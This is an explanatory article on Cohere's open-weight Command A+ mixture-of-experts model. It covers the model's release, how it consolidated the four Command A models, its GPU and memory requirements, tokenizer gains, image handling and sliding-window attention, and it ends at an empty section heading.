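# Command A+: Cohere's open mixture-of-experts model for enterprise use

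## The release and the background needed to follow it

Command A+ is a large language model that the Canadian company Cohere built for companies and public bodies to use for work such as answering questions from internal documents, reading invoices and charts, and querying databases. Cohere released it on 20 May 2026 and put its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anyone may download them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Cohere's earlier Command R models required a separate agreement for commercial use, as VentureBeat noted on the day of the release.

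A customer without suitable hardware can use the same model through Cohere's API, which lets a program send text to a model on Cohere's machines and get text back. Calls are free up to a rate limit, according to Cohere's developer documentation. For production use, the company directs customers to Model Vault, a service in which it runs the model for them in a dedicated environment. In its launch post, *Introducing Command A+* (2026), Cohere said it had optimised the model for reasoning, multi-step tasks with tools, answering from retrieved documents, work in many languages, and documents that mix text with images. In a press release the same day, Cohere (2026) named narrower jobs, including writing database queries in several steps and analysing financial documents.

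### Cohere

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, all former computer science students at the University of Toronto, founded Cohere, according to the university's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. Gomez, the chief executive, previously worked at Google and co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Cohere was founded in 2019, is based in Toronto and sells customisable AI tools to businesses rather than consumers, according to *英伟达站台参投，加拿大AI新贵估值突破200亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. It also seeks government customers. Shortly before the release, Cohere agreed to join forces with the German company Aleph Alpha, and it plans a second headquarters in Berlin.

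Cohere has grown quickly since August 2025, when investors valued it at $6.8 billion (Reuters, *AI startup Cohere valued at $6.8 billion in latest fundraising*, 2025). By October 2026, its valuation had reached $20.5 billion before new money, in a funding round of up to $5 billion. The Canadian government had agreed to contribute up to $1.14 billion to the round. Cohere then had 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year earlier, according to Dina's *‘Frontier fatalism’* (2026). Its customers include Bell Canada, Fujitsu, PwC, and the banks RBC and TD.

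### How a model of this kind works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the input into tokens. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest case, an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 cycles.

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which changes the list in two steps. The attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "it" can come to reflect the noun it refers to. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's list separately. Both steps consist mostly of multiplications by the model's parameters, also called weights. Command A+ has 218 billion parameters, which training repeatedly adjusted to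 make the model's predictions fit the training data better.

In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. The earlier Command A models were dense, with 111 or 112 billion parameters each. Command A+ is the last model in that family and Cohere's first mixture-of-experts model, according to the company's release note. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller feed-forward networks side by side, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Command A+ has 128 experts in such a layer. The router picks 8 for each token, and one further expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses about 25 billion parameters, a little over a tenth of the total and less than a quarter of what the dense Command A used.

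Using only some of the experts for each token saves computation but not memory. The next token may need any of the experts, so all 218 billion parameters must stay in memory, where they take up 436 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. This is why Cohere set out to store most of them in fewer bits.

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Cohere gives 128,000 tokens for the input and up to 64,000 for the output. On its *Command A+* page, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists the sum of the two, 192,000 tokens, and equates that to about 288 A4 pages. By the same conversion, the input alone can hold roughly 190 pages, enough for a long contract with its annexes.

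Command A+ is also a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The model card (the technical description that accompanies the download) from Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, gives an example. Given a riddle about something that has keys but opens no locks, the model writes a short passage identifying it as a piano or a keyboard before writing its reply. These steps are made of tokens, like the answer, so they take time and computing power to generate, and on hard questions they can be much longer than the answer.

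An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, which are programs such as a search engine or a database. The model only writes the request. The surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. In the model card's example, a user asks for a sales summary for a particular day. The model writes a call to a sales database with that date, receives the totals and uses them to write the answer.

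Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a related technique in which software searches a collection of documents when a question comes in and adds the most relevant passages to the input. The model then answers from those passages instead of from what it learned in training. Companies rely heavily on RAG because their contracts and emails were never in the training data. The training data also lacks recent events. The knowledge cutoff of Command A+, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, is 1 April 2025, more than thirteen months before the release.

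### Specifications

The figures below come from Cohere's documentation and the model card.

| Property | Command A+ |
|---|---|
| Model name | command-a-plus-05-2026 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Design | Mixture-of-experts transformer |
| Total parameters | 218 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 25 billion |
| Input | Text and images, up to 128,000 tokens |
| Output | Text, up to 64,000 tokens |
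| Languages | 48, including all official EU languages |
| Knowledge cutoff | 1 April 2025 |
| Minimum hardware, 4-bit version | 1 Nvidia B200 or 2 Nvidia H100 |
| Minimum hardware, 8-bit version | 2 B200 or 4 H100 |
| Minimum hardware, 16-bit version | 4 B200 or 8 H100 |

The H100 and the newer B200 are GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation in data centres. The minimum is enough to load and run the model. A company with thousands of employees using it at once would need more. Cohere ran its speed tests on a machine with eight B200s.

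Cohere's press release lists 24 billion active parameters, while the model card, launch post and documentation all list 25 billion. The difference may come from rounding or from what Cohere counted. The press release also gives its figure "per prompt", which is imprecise. The router chooses experts again for every token, so all but the shortest prompts will use far more than 25 billion parameters in total.

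### Why run a model on one's own servers

Most organisations that use a language model rent it and send their text to the provider's data centre. For a bank, a hospital or a defence ministry, that may break the law or its own rules. Cohere offers Command A+ for private clouds, customers' own premises and air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Cost is another motive, because an organisation that has already bought its GPUs does not pay for each token. It also decides when the model changes and can train the weights further on its own data. Frosst said in the press release that organisations should "own their intelligence layer instead of renting it".

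Within weeks of the release, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 15 June). Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers who had built on either model went without it for more than two weeks. Customers who run a model from weights on their own disks avoid this risk of renting, because nobody can switch off their copy in that way.

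An organisation that hosts its own model has to buy or lease the GPUs, keep engineers who can run them, and take over the security work that a provider would otherwise do. It is also limited to models whose weights it can get, and the strongest models can only be rented.

Open-weight models are models whose weights can be downloaded. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can reproduce the model. Cohere calls Command A+ open source but describes its training data only in general terms, so the model is open-weight in Lambert's sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that provided the information about training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

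### The open-weight field in 2026

Chinese laboratories dominated open-weight models when Command A+ came out. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on 30 April 2026 the ten highest-scoring open-weight models on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, all came from China. The highest-scoring models from other countries were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Three of the Chinese models, Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, came close to the leading proprietary models at between a sixth and a half of the price.

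Several of these rivals were much larger than Command A+. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), Kimi K2.6 at 1.1 trillion and GLM-5.1 at 754 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro's files take up 865 gigabytes, while two H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory between them, so an organisation with a single small server could not have run the model.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was a closer match and a difficult competitor for Cohere. DeepSeek had released it four weeks earlier under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. It has 284 billion parameters with 13 billion active, so it needs roughly half as much computation per token as Command A+, and its context window is a million tokens. However, its files come to 160 gigabytes, which would fill two H100s and leave no room for a conversation's working data. Command A+ therefore had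 an advantage on the smallest hardware. Its origin also helped with governments and companies that will not use a Chinese model.

Independent testing at launch, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026), placed the model level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and just above Nemotron 3 Super. The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet* puts Gemma 4 31B and the French Mistral Medium 3.5 at about the same level. These results put Command A+ among the better open-weight models from outside China. VentureBeat pointed out that it was behind the latest models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, the maker of GLM.

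Observers disagreed about how far open models trailed proprietary ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had just evaluated DeepSeek V4 and concluded that open models were falling further behind the American frontier. Brand and Lambert (2026) discussed this finding in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, four days before Cohere's release. The Mozilla analysts later put the lag at about four months. In late June, Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#22)*, counted Cohere among the companies broadening a field that a handful of mostly Chinese firms had dominated a year earlier.

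According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

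## How four Command A models became one

Between March and August 2025, Cohere released four large models under the Command A name, each for a different kind of work. Nine months later, it released Command A+, a single model for all four kinds of work. Cohere said at the launch that it had set out to build a unified model that customers could deploy more easily and run on their own machines.

### The four models of 2025

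Command A, the general model of the family, came first, in March 2025. It answered questions from retrieved documents, called tools and worked in 23 languages. It had 111 billion parameters and a context window of 256,000 tokens, and it needed two GPUs, either A100s or H100s. Its throughput was two and a half times that of its predecessor, Command R+, according to Cohere's *Announcing Command A*. It could not take images, and its answers were limited to 8,000 tokens. Cohere trained it to write a plan before calling a tool, but it was not a reasoning model.

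Command A Vision followed on 31 July with 112 billion parameters. It accepted up to 20 images per request (Cohere, 2025). It could extract structured data from invoices and forms, or look for hazards in photographs of industrial sites, according to The Decoder's *Cohere's new vision model can process images, diagrams, PDFs*. It officially supported only six languages, all Western European, so companies could not count on it to read scanned paperwork in Polish or Japanese.

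Command A Reasoning, released on 21 August, was Cohere's first reasoning model. Cohere built it for agents and long documents, and raised the output limit to 32,000 tokens to make room for intermediate reasoning steps. Like Command A, it supported 23 languages, had a 256,000-token context window, and accepted only text input.

Cohere (2025) introduced Command A Translate a week later as its first machine translation model. It also covered 23 languages, but its context window was only 8,000 tokens, or about 12 A4 pages. Customers had to split longer contracts into pieces, and the same legal term could be translated differently in each.

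The table combines the comparison in Cohere's launch post with Cohere's model overview. "Not listed" means the overview does not mention the ability for that model.

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning | Images | Tools | Languages | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 111 billion | No | No | Yes | 23 | 256,000 |
| Command A Vision | 112 billion | No | Yes | Not listed | 6 | 128,000 |
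| Command A Reasoning | 111 billion | Yes | No | Yes | 23 | 256,000 |
| Command A Translate | 111 billion | Not listed | No | Not listed | 23 | 8,000 |
| Command A+ | 218 billion (25 billion active) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 48 | 128,000 |

Command A+ was the first Cohere model that could look at a chart and then reason about it at length, which none of the four Command A models could do.

### What four models cost to run

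A customer who wanted the abilities of all four models had to keep all four in memory, each on its own GPUs, because loading more than a hundred gigabytes from disk for each request would have been far too slow.

Cohere's published minimums allow a rough estimate of how many GPUs the models need. Command A needs two H100s, which hold 160 gigabytes between them. Its weights take up 222 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 111 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the two-GPU minimum must assume about 8 bits. The other three models are almost exactly the same size and should also need two each, so running all four would take eight H100s, compared with four for Command A+ at 8 bits.

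More compression lowers both numbers. Command A Reasoning can run on a single H100 if the customer accepts a 128,000-token window, according to The Decoder's *Cohere unveils Command A Reasoning, a model for enterprise research and workflows*. That requires around 4 bits per parameter. If the other three models compress equally well, the set fits on four H100s, while Command A+ fits on two.

| What the customer runs | H100s at 8 bits | H100s at about 4 bits |
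|---|---|---|
| One of the 2025 models | 2 | 1 |
| Two of them | 4 | 2 |
| Three of them | 6 | 3 |
| All four | 8 | 4 |
| Command A+ | 4 | 2 |

So Command A+ halves the minimum number of GPUs for a customer who ran all four models. A customer who ran two needs the same number as before, and one who ran only Command A needs twice as many. Probably few customers ran all four, since Command A Reasoning could do most of what Command A did.

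Busy customers also save because different jobs can share the same GPUs when one model does them all. A company might translate documents overnight and answer staff questions during the day. With separate models, it would have to buy enough GPUs for the peak load of each, and the translation GPUs would be idle all day.

Separate models also need software to route each request, and some requests need several models. For example, a manager might want an answer in Polish about whether the penalty clause in a scanned Italian supply contract covers last month's late deliveries. Command A Vision would transcribe the scan, Command A Reasoning would read the transcript and query the delivery database, and Command A Translate would translate the result into Polish. If the first model misreads a figure in a table, the second cannot check it against the scan because it receives only the transcript.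 Command A+ can keep the scan, the database results and the question in one context window and answer directly in Polish.

Separate models also take more work to maintain. Each needs its own prompts, tests and security review, and developers have to remember that one accepts 256,000 tokens and another 8,000. Combining the models removes most of this work, but it also means that every upgrade affects every task. A bank that installs a new version for its better reasoning has to check again that translation and invoice reading still work, whereas with four models it could have replaced only the one used for reasoning.

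### How Cohere merged specialists into the first Command A

Cohere had faced a similar problem when training Command A. Different teams wanted to train the model for different skills, and the best data and methods for one skill did not suit another. Cohere's technical report, *Command A: An Enterprise-Ready Large Language Model* (2025), describes how the company trained six specialist models separately and then averaged them into one. The report calls them "expert models", but each was a complete 111-billion-parameter model, unlike the small experts inside a mixture-of-experts layer.

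The process began with a base model that had learned to predict text. Cohere trained it on example answers until it could follow instructions, then made six copies. Each copy received further training in one area: code, safety, retrieval-augmented generation, mathematics, languages, or general work with long documents. Cohere then merged the six by taking a weighted average of every parameter:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + \dots + w_6\theta_6$$

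Here $\theta_1$ to $\theta_6$ are the parameters of the six specialists, and $w_1$ to $w_6$ are their shares in the mix, which add up to 1. If only two specialists were mixed in equal shares, a parameter that is 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other would become 0.6.

Cohere then trained six new specialists, starting from the merged model. This time it used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the better ones more likely. A program could check the answers for code and mathematics, while for safety and languages Cohere used pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. It then merged these six models and trained the result further on human preferences.

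Merging takes little compute because it needs no training. Finding good shares was slow because Cohere tracked about 500 measurements and had to test each candidate mix. Giving the code specialist a larger share usually improved code, but Cohere couldn't easily predict which other skill would get worse. Some specialists were also incompatible because their training data used slightly different styles or formats. Cohere found that keeping the six specialists consistent mattered more than making each as strong as possible, and it mixed a little of the other areas' data into each one's training.

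Merging lowered the specialists' performance by an average of 1.8 percent, with the largest drop in code. The code specialist scored 64.6 percent at translating programs from COBOL, an old language still common in banks, into the modern language Python, while the finished Command A scored 55.7 percent. But the finished model did better than the specialist on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, scoring 26.8 percent to the specialist's 23.4 percent.

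Polishing repaired some of the damage. When human judges compared answers to coding questions, they preferred an earlier merged version to OpenAI's GPT-4o 30 percent of the time and the finished model 46.8 percent of the time, counting ties as half a win. Cohere made all of these measurements itself.

The technical report also contains an early version of Cohere's argument for Command A+, that a merged model needs less memory than a set of specialist models plus software that routes questions among them. But within five months of releasing Command A, Cohere was selling specialist models again.

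### What is known about the making of Command A+

Cohere does not appear to have published how it combined the four models' abilities in Command A+. The launch post describes the result, and there is no technical report like the one from 2025.

Cohere cannot have made Command A+ simply by averaging the four older models. Averaging requires every parameter in one model to have a counterpart in the others, and a mixture-of-experts model with 218 billion parameters does not match a dense one with 111 billion. Cohere may instead have trained specialists of the new design and merged them, or trained one model on a mixture of all the data.

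Cohere's launch results also do not show that Command A+ translates as well as Command A Translate, the specialist model it was meant to absorb. For images, Cohere compared Command A+ with Command A Vision and reported gains on every test it listed. For reasoning and agent work, it reported large gains over Command A Reasoning. But for translation it also used Command A Reasoning as the baseline, not Command A Translate.

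### What customers gave up

Command A+ has a context window half as long as those of Command A and Command A Reasoning. By the conversion used earlier, the limit fell from about 380 pages to 190. A customer who used to put a whole case file into one request may now have to split the file or search it first.

The shorter context window will matter little to many customers. Command A became less reliable as its inputs grew longer. On RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long inputs, Cohere measured scores of 97.2 percent at 4,000 tokens, 90.0 at 128,000 and 84.6 at 256,000. The downloadable version was also set to 128,000 tokens by default, according to its model card, so anyone who wanted more had to change the configuration. No context length was lost for users of Command A Vision, and the new window is sixteen times as long as Command A Translate's. The maximum output also rose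 to 64,000 tokens, twice that of Command A Reasoning.

The other drawback is memory, because Command A+ has almost twice as many parameters to store as any one of its predecessors, though it uses far fewer for each token. That trade-off suits a company with enough users to keep its GPUs busy. A small office with one GPU and a handful of users would have been better off with a compressed version of Command A Reasoning. Cohere still listed all four older models as live in August 2026.

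### The specialists return

Twenty days after releasing Command A+, the last of the Command A family, Cohere started a new family with a model for software development. *Introducing North Mini Code* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Its context window is 256,000 tokens, a length Cohere had dropped in Command A+. At 8 bits, its weights take up about 30 gigabytes, so it fits easily on one H100.

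One reason to build such a model is that developers can run it on machines too small to hold Command A+. Another is that it can be trained mainly on code, which made up 70 percent of the training data in the first stage after the base model and 61 percent in the second. Cohere split the training this way because otherwise 20 billion tokens of other material often outweighed 1.5 billion tokens of high-quality code, and the model performed worse. Cohere had met much the same conflict between skills when merging Command A, where code was also the skill at risk.

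North Small Translate, a translation-only model released on 10 September, is harder to reconcile with consolidation. It has the same total and active parameter counts as Command A+ and needs the same minimum hardware, which suggests that Cohere built both from the same base model, though it has not said so. The new model accepts text but not images, and its input limit is 16,000 tokens. The downloadable weights are for non-commercial use.

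Cohere's *Introducing North Small Translate* (2026) reports that the model scored 83.6 out of 100 on a translation benchmark covering more than 50 languages, against 81.4 for the translation service DeepL and 68.2 for Google Translate. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the marking. Cohere describes Command A+'s performance at translation as "decent", and its figures put the cost at $5,158 per million tasks, compared with $676 for North Small Translate. Both models do about the same amount of computation per token, so the most likely explanation is that North Small Translate writes far fewer tokens, an average of 661 per task.

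A customer running both models on its own servers needs four H100s at 4-bit precision and has to store 436 billion parameters, compared with 445 billion for the four 2025 models. For a company that translates in bulk, a single model was enough for less than four months. A single model still makes sense for a company whose translation is mostly incidental, such as answering a Polish manager's question about an Italian contract, because a separate translation model would be idle most of the time.

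Cohere's other releases since May have been narrow too. They include Parse, which turns documents into structured text; a speech recognition model for Arabic; and *North Micro Vision Instruct*, a small model for images with 2.4 billion parameters. Most of these do jobs that a large general model would do slowly or not at all, so they are weak evidence against consolidation. A change to Cohere's hosting service, Model Vault, is stronger evidence. By late November, the service offered models from DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and others alongside Cohere's own, and Cohere was inviting customers to pick the right one for each task.

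Cohere had released no general successor to Command A+ by early December 2026. Its release notes up to late November list only specialised models after Command A+, and in December its product menu still listed Command as its line of general language models. A successor would presumably belong to the North family, which so far includes Micro (2.4 billion parameters), Mini (30 billion) and Small (218 billion). Those names leave room for a larger model.

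## How text, images and long documents enter the model

Every input to Command A+, whether an Arabic email, a scanned invoice or a 150-page contract, has to become a sequence of lists of numbers before the first layer can process it. A tokenizer starts this conversion for text, while images are converted differently. The length of the sequence determines how much memory a request takes.

### Splitting text into tokens

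A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed list, called its vocabulary. Command A+ has a vocabulary of 262,144 entries, according to Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures*. Each entry has a number, and for each number the model stores a list of parameters that represents the token at the start of the first layer.

Developers usually use a program to build the vocabulary from a large sample of text. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. The program finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new piece, and counts again. In English, "t" and "h" might merge early, then "th" and "e". After many thousands of merges, most common words have their own entry, and the program stops when the vocabulary is full.

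The languages in the sample therefore share a limited number of entries. If only a small share of the sample is Korean, few Korean words occur often enough to get their own entry, and the tokenizer builds the rest from short fragments. The script also matters because, in the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two, and a Japanese or Korean character usually three. Arabic, Japanese and Korean therefore need more merges to reach the same number of tokens. Arabic also attaches "and" and "the" to the following word, so the count for one noun is split among several written forms.

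Command A+ is the first model to use Cohere's latest tokenizer. Cohere says the tokenizer improves efficiency over its predecessor by 20 percent for Arabic, 18 percent for Japanese and 16 percent for Korean. VentureBeat interpreted these figures as reductions in token count. If that is right, an Arabic text that used to take 1,000 tokens now takes 800, so it costs a fifth less at the same price per token, and the context window holds a quarter more Arabic text.

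| Language | Tokens for a text that used to take 1,000 | Extra text in a window of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 800 | 25% |
| Japanese | 820 | 22% |
| Korean | 840 | 19% |

Cohere's wording could also mean a smaller gain. Its chart shows other tokenizers' token counts as multiples of the new one's. If the 20 percent means that the old tokenizer needed 1.2 times as many tokens, then 1,000 Arabic tokens become 833, the cost falls by a sixth and the context window holds a fifth more text. The tokenizer comes with the download, so customers can check the gain by counting tokens in their own documents.

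On a customer's own GPUs, the new tokenizer saves time, because an Arabic answer that would have taken 1,000 cycles to generate takes about 800. It also makes up for a little of the context lost when Cohere halved Command A's window. At best, 128,000 of the new tokens hold as much Arabic as 160,000 of the old ones.

### From 23 languages to 48

Cohere trained Command A on 23 languages, including 11 of the EU's 24 official languages. Cohere Labs lists 25 more for Command A+. Thirteen of these are the remaining EU languages, including Bulgarian, Danish, Hungarian, Irish and Maltese. The others are Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu from South Asia; Filipino, Malay and Thai from Southeast Asia; and Catalan, Icelandic, Norwegian and Serbian. The list includes no language native to sub-Saharan Africa.

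Cohere tested the wider coverage with translation and mathematics, and reported gains over Command A Reasoning in both. The translation test, WMT24++, is a public collection of English texts with human translations into dozens of languages. The model translates the English, and a second model, xCOMET-XL, scores the result. Developers trained xCOMET-XL on human ratings of translations, so it can give a high score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference. It is probably less reliable for languages with few such ratings.

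Cohere averaged the scores over 50 varieties, which are the 47 supported languages other than English, with Arabic, Portuguese and Chinese each counted in two regional forms. The public collection had no Irish or Maltese, so Cohere made its own translations, and it converted the Serbian texts to the Cyrillic script. Homemade test sets are harder for outsiders to check, but these can hardly have distorted the average, since a 10-point error in the Irish score would move it by only 0.2 points if each variety counts equally. The use of an average is a bigger problem for anyone who needs a particular language, because an Irish public body, for example, cannot tell from it whether the model writes acceptable Irish.

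The mathematics test, MT-AIME, is a translation of AIME 2025, an American competition for strong secondary school students, made with Cohere's Command A Translate. It has 30 questions, each with a whole number as its answer, and Cohere used the Arabic, Japanese and Korean versions. A mistranslated condition can make a question impossible to solve, which would lower any model's score. Text from a Cohere model might also suit other Cohere models, but that would matter less here than in a comparison with a competitor, since both models tested are Cohere's. Because the answers are numbers, the test measures whether a model can understand a question in Korean and reason from it, but not how well it writes Korean.

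Cohere claimed that the model outperformed Mistral Medium 3.5 in Korean, Japanese, Hebrew, Chinese and Arabic, according to a summary by the news aggregator traeai. The claimed lead in Arabic was 5 points over Mistral's model and 10 over DeepSeek V4 Pro, but those margins are hard to interpret without the name of the test. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) found in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* that a small group of the model's experts matters far more for Arabic than for other languages.

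### Turning images into input

Models that accept images usually process them with a second, smaller network called a vision encoder, because an image has no words to look up in a vocabulary. Software first resizes the image and cuts it into small squares. The encoder turns the squares into lists of numbers that represent what is in them, such as an edge, part of a letter or a bar in a chart. A further step converts these lists to the length that the language model uses for its tokens. The converted lists are then placed in the sequence with the text, for example between the question "What is the total on this invoice?" and the start of the answer. Attention can then connect the word "total" with the part of the scan that contains the amount.

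The published code for Command A+ fits this description. In the version for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the text part of the model accepts either token numbers or ready-made lists of numbers and processes both through the same layers. The model card does not describe the encoder or say how many tokens an image takes up, so a customer planning to send a hundred scanned pages in one request should first check how many tokens a few of them use.

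The download also includes a file of settings for preparing images. Soon after the release, a user told Cohere Labs that this file differed between the 16-bit version and the two smaller versions, and Cohere Labs made the files match. Until then, the same scan could have reached the model in a different form depending on which version the customer ran. If an early download gives odd results with images, this file is the first thing to check.

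In its press release, Cohere (2026) gave charts, PDFs, slides and complex reports as the intended uses. Its image tests come mostly from academic research:

| Test | What it asks | Command A Vision | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | University-level questions in many subjects that depend on a diagram, chart, photograph or other image | 65.3% | 75.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | A harder version, with more answer options and without questions that a model could answer from the text alone | Not given | 63% |
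| MathVista | Mathematics problems based on figures, graphs and geometric drawings | 73.5% | 80.6% |
| CharXiv reasoning | Questions about charts from scientific papers that require combining several pieces of information | 46.9% | 52.7% |

In Cohere's own measurements, Command A+ gave fewer wrong answers than Command A Vision. The number fell by more than a quarter on MMMU and MathVista, but by only about a tenth on CharXiv, the test closest to reading charts in a business report. Command A+ still got nearly half of the CharXiv questions wrong. Some of the improvement may come from reasoning rather than better vision, because Command A+ is a reasoning model and Command A Vision is not, and reasoning helps with any question that needs several steps.

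Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside evaluator, also reported 63 percent on MMMU-Pro, between Claude 4.5 Haiku at 59 and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano at 65. All four tests are wholly or mainly in English, so they don't measure how well the new model reads a scanned invoice in Polish or Thai.

### How attention covers a long document

Once text and images are in one sequence, the attention step has to find the parts that matter for the next token. In each layer, the model computes three shorter lists from every token's list: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

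$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $q_t$ is the query of the token at position $t$, $k_s$ and $v_s$ are the key and value at position $s$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. For example, a pronoun's query might match the key of the noun it stands for, so that noun's value gets a large weight.

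The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the input's length. An input of 128,000 tokens requires about 8 billion comparisons per layer, and each layer repeats this process in many parallel units called heads. Command A+ avoids most of these comparisons by restricting three of every four layers to a sliding window, where each token can draw only on the most recent part of the text. The fourth layer is global, so each token can draw on everything before it. Raschka counts 24 sliding-window layers and 8 global ones.

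The window is probably 4,096 tokens long, or about six pages. Hugging Face's *Cohere2 MoE*, the documentation for this type of model, gives that as the default, and Command A used the same size. Some other documented defaults, such as 40 layers, do not match the released model, so the figure is not certain. At that size, a sliding-window layer makes about half a billion comparisons per head instead of 8 billion.

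The two kinds of layer also treat word order differently. Attention as described so far depends only on content, so it would give "the bank sued the supplier" and "the supplier sued the bank" much the same treatment. The sliding-window layers correct this with rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, with $R_m$ standing for the rotation at position $m$,

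$$(R_m q) \cdot (R_n k) = q \cdot (R_{n-m}\, k)$$

The result depends on the distance between the two tokens, $n-m$, not on their positions in the document. Models often become unreliable at distances that were rare or absent in training. Inside a window of 4,096 tokens, the distance never exceeds 4,095, and even short training texts contain many examples of each distance.

The global layers use no position information, as the vLLM code confirms. They match tokens only by content, so the distance between two tokens, whether 10 or 100,000, does not directly affect the match. They can still use word order indirectly, because the sliding-window layers have already encoded it in the lists that the global layers receive.

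If a contract defines "Delivery Date" on page 3 and sets a penalty for missing it on page 150, the sliding-window layers can interpret the penalty clause from the words around it, and a global layer can retrieve the definition directly. Without global layers, information from page 3 could move forward by only one window per layer, or at most about 98,000 tokens after 24 layers. That is less than the full input, and each step would probably blur the information.

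Cohere introduced this arrangement in Command A. Among the models in Raschka's collection, Olmo 3 and Arcee's Trinity Large also have a three-to-one ratio, while Google's Gemma 4 31B has five sliding-window layers for each global one.

### The memory a long document needs

The model needs the keys and values of earlier tokens again for every token it generates. Serving software therefore keeps them in GPU memory, in the KV cache. Its size is

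$$\text{cache} = 2 \times b \times h \times d \times \left(L_g\, T + L_w \min(T, W)\right)$$

The 2 stands for one key and one value. $b$ is the number of bytes per stored number, $h$ is the number of key-value heads, and $d$ is the length of each key or value. $L_g$ and $L_w$ are the numbers of global and sliding-window layers, $T$ is the number of tokens in the sequence, and $W$ is the window length in tokens. A sliding-window layer needs at most the last $W$ tokens, so its part of the cache stops growing once the sequence reaches $W$ tokens.

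Raschka puts the cache at 128 kibibytes per token over all 32 layers, which is 4,096 bytes per layer. That corresponds to two bytes per number, as Cohere Labs keeps the cache at full precision even in the 4-bit version, and to 1,024 numbers each for the key and the value. With Hugging Face's default length of 128, there would be eight key-value heads. For a full input of 128,000 tokens, the calculation is:

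- Global layers: 8 × 128,000 × 4,096 bytes = 4.2 gigabytes
- Sliding-window layers: 24 × 4,096 × 4,096 bytes = 0.4 gigabytes

The cache takes 4.6 gigabytes in total. If all 32 layers were global, it would take 16.8 gigabytes, so the sliding windows save 73 percent. If the window turns out to be 8,192 tokens, the cache would take 5.0 gigabytes and the saving would still be 70 percent. The saving is smaller for shorter inputs, and there is none for inputs that fit inside the window.

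| Tokens in the sequence | Cache if all layers were global | Cache in Command A+ | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.5 GB | 0.5 GB | 0% |
| 16,000 | 2.1 GB | 0.9 GB | 56% |
| 64,000 | 8.4 GB | 2.5 GB | 70% |
| 128,000 | 16.8 GB | 4.6 GB | 73% |
| 192,000 | 25.2 GB | 6.7 GB | 73% |

Each user needs a separate cache, so the saving grows with the number of users. Ten users who each fill the input limit need 46 gigabytes in total. With only global layers, they would need 168 gigabytes, which is more than two H100s can hold even before the model's weights are loaded. The windows save this memory only if the serving software discards the keys and values that fall outside them.

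These figures already include a second memory saving from grouped-query attention, in which each group of 16 query heads shares one key-value head. If every query head had its own keys and values, the cache would be 16 times as large, or about 74 gigabytes for one full input.

Some competitors compress their caches further. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses 5.4 kibibytes per token, according to Raschka's figures. At that rate, a sequence of about a million tokens would take 5.8 gigabytes, not much more than Command A+ needs for 128,000. Command A+'s weights take up less memory than V4 Flash's, but each long document uses more of what remains.

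### How much fits, and how well the model uses it

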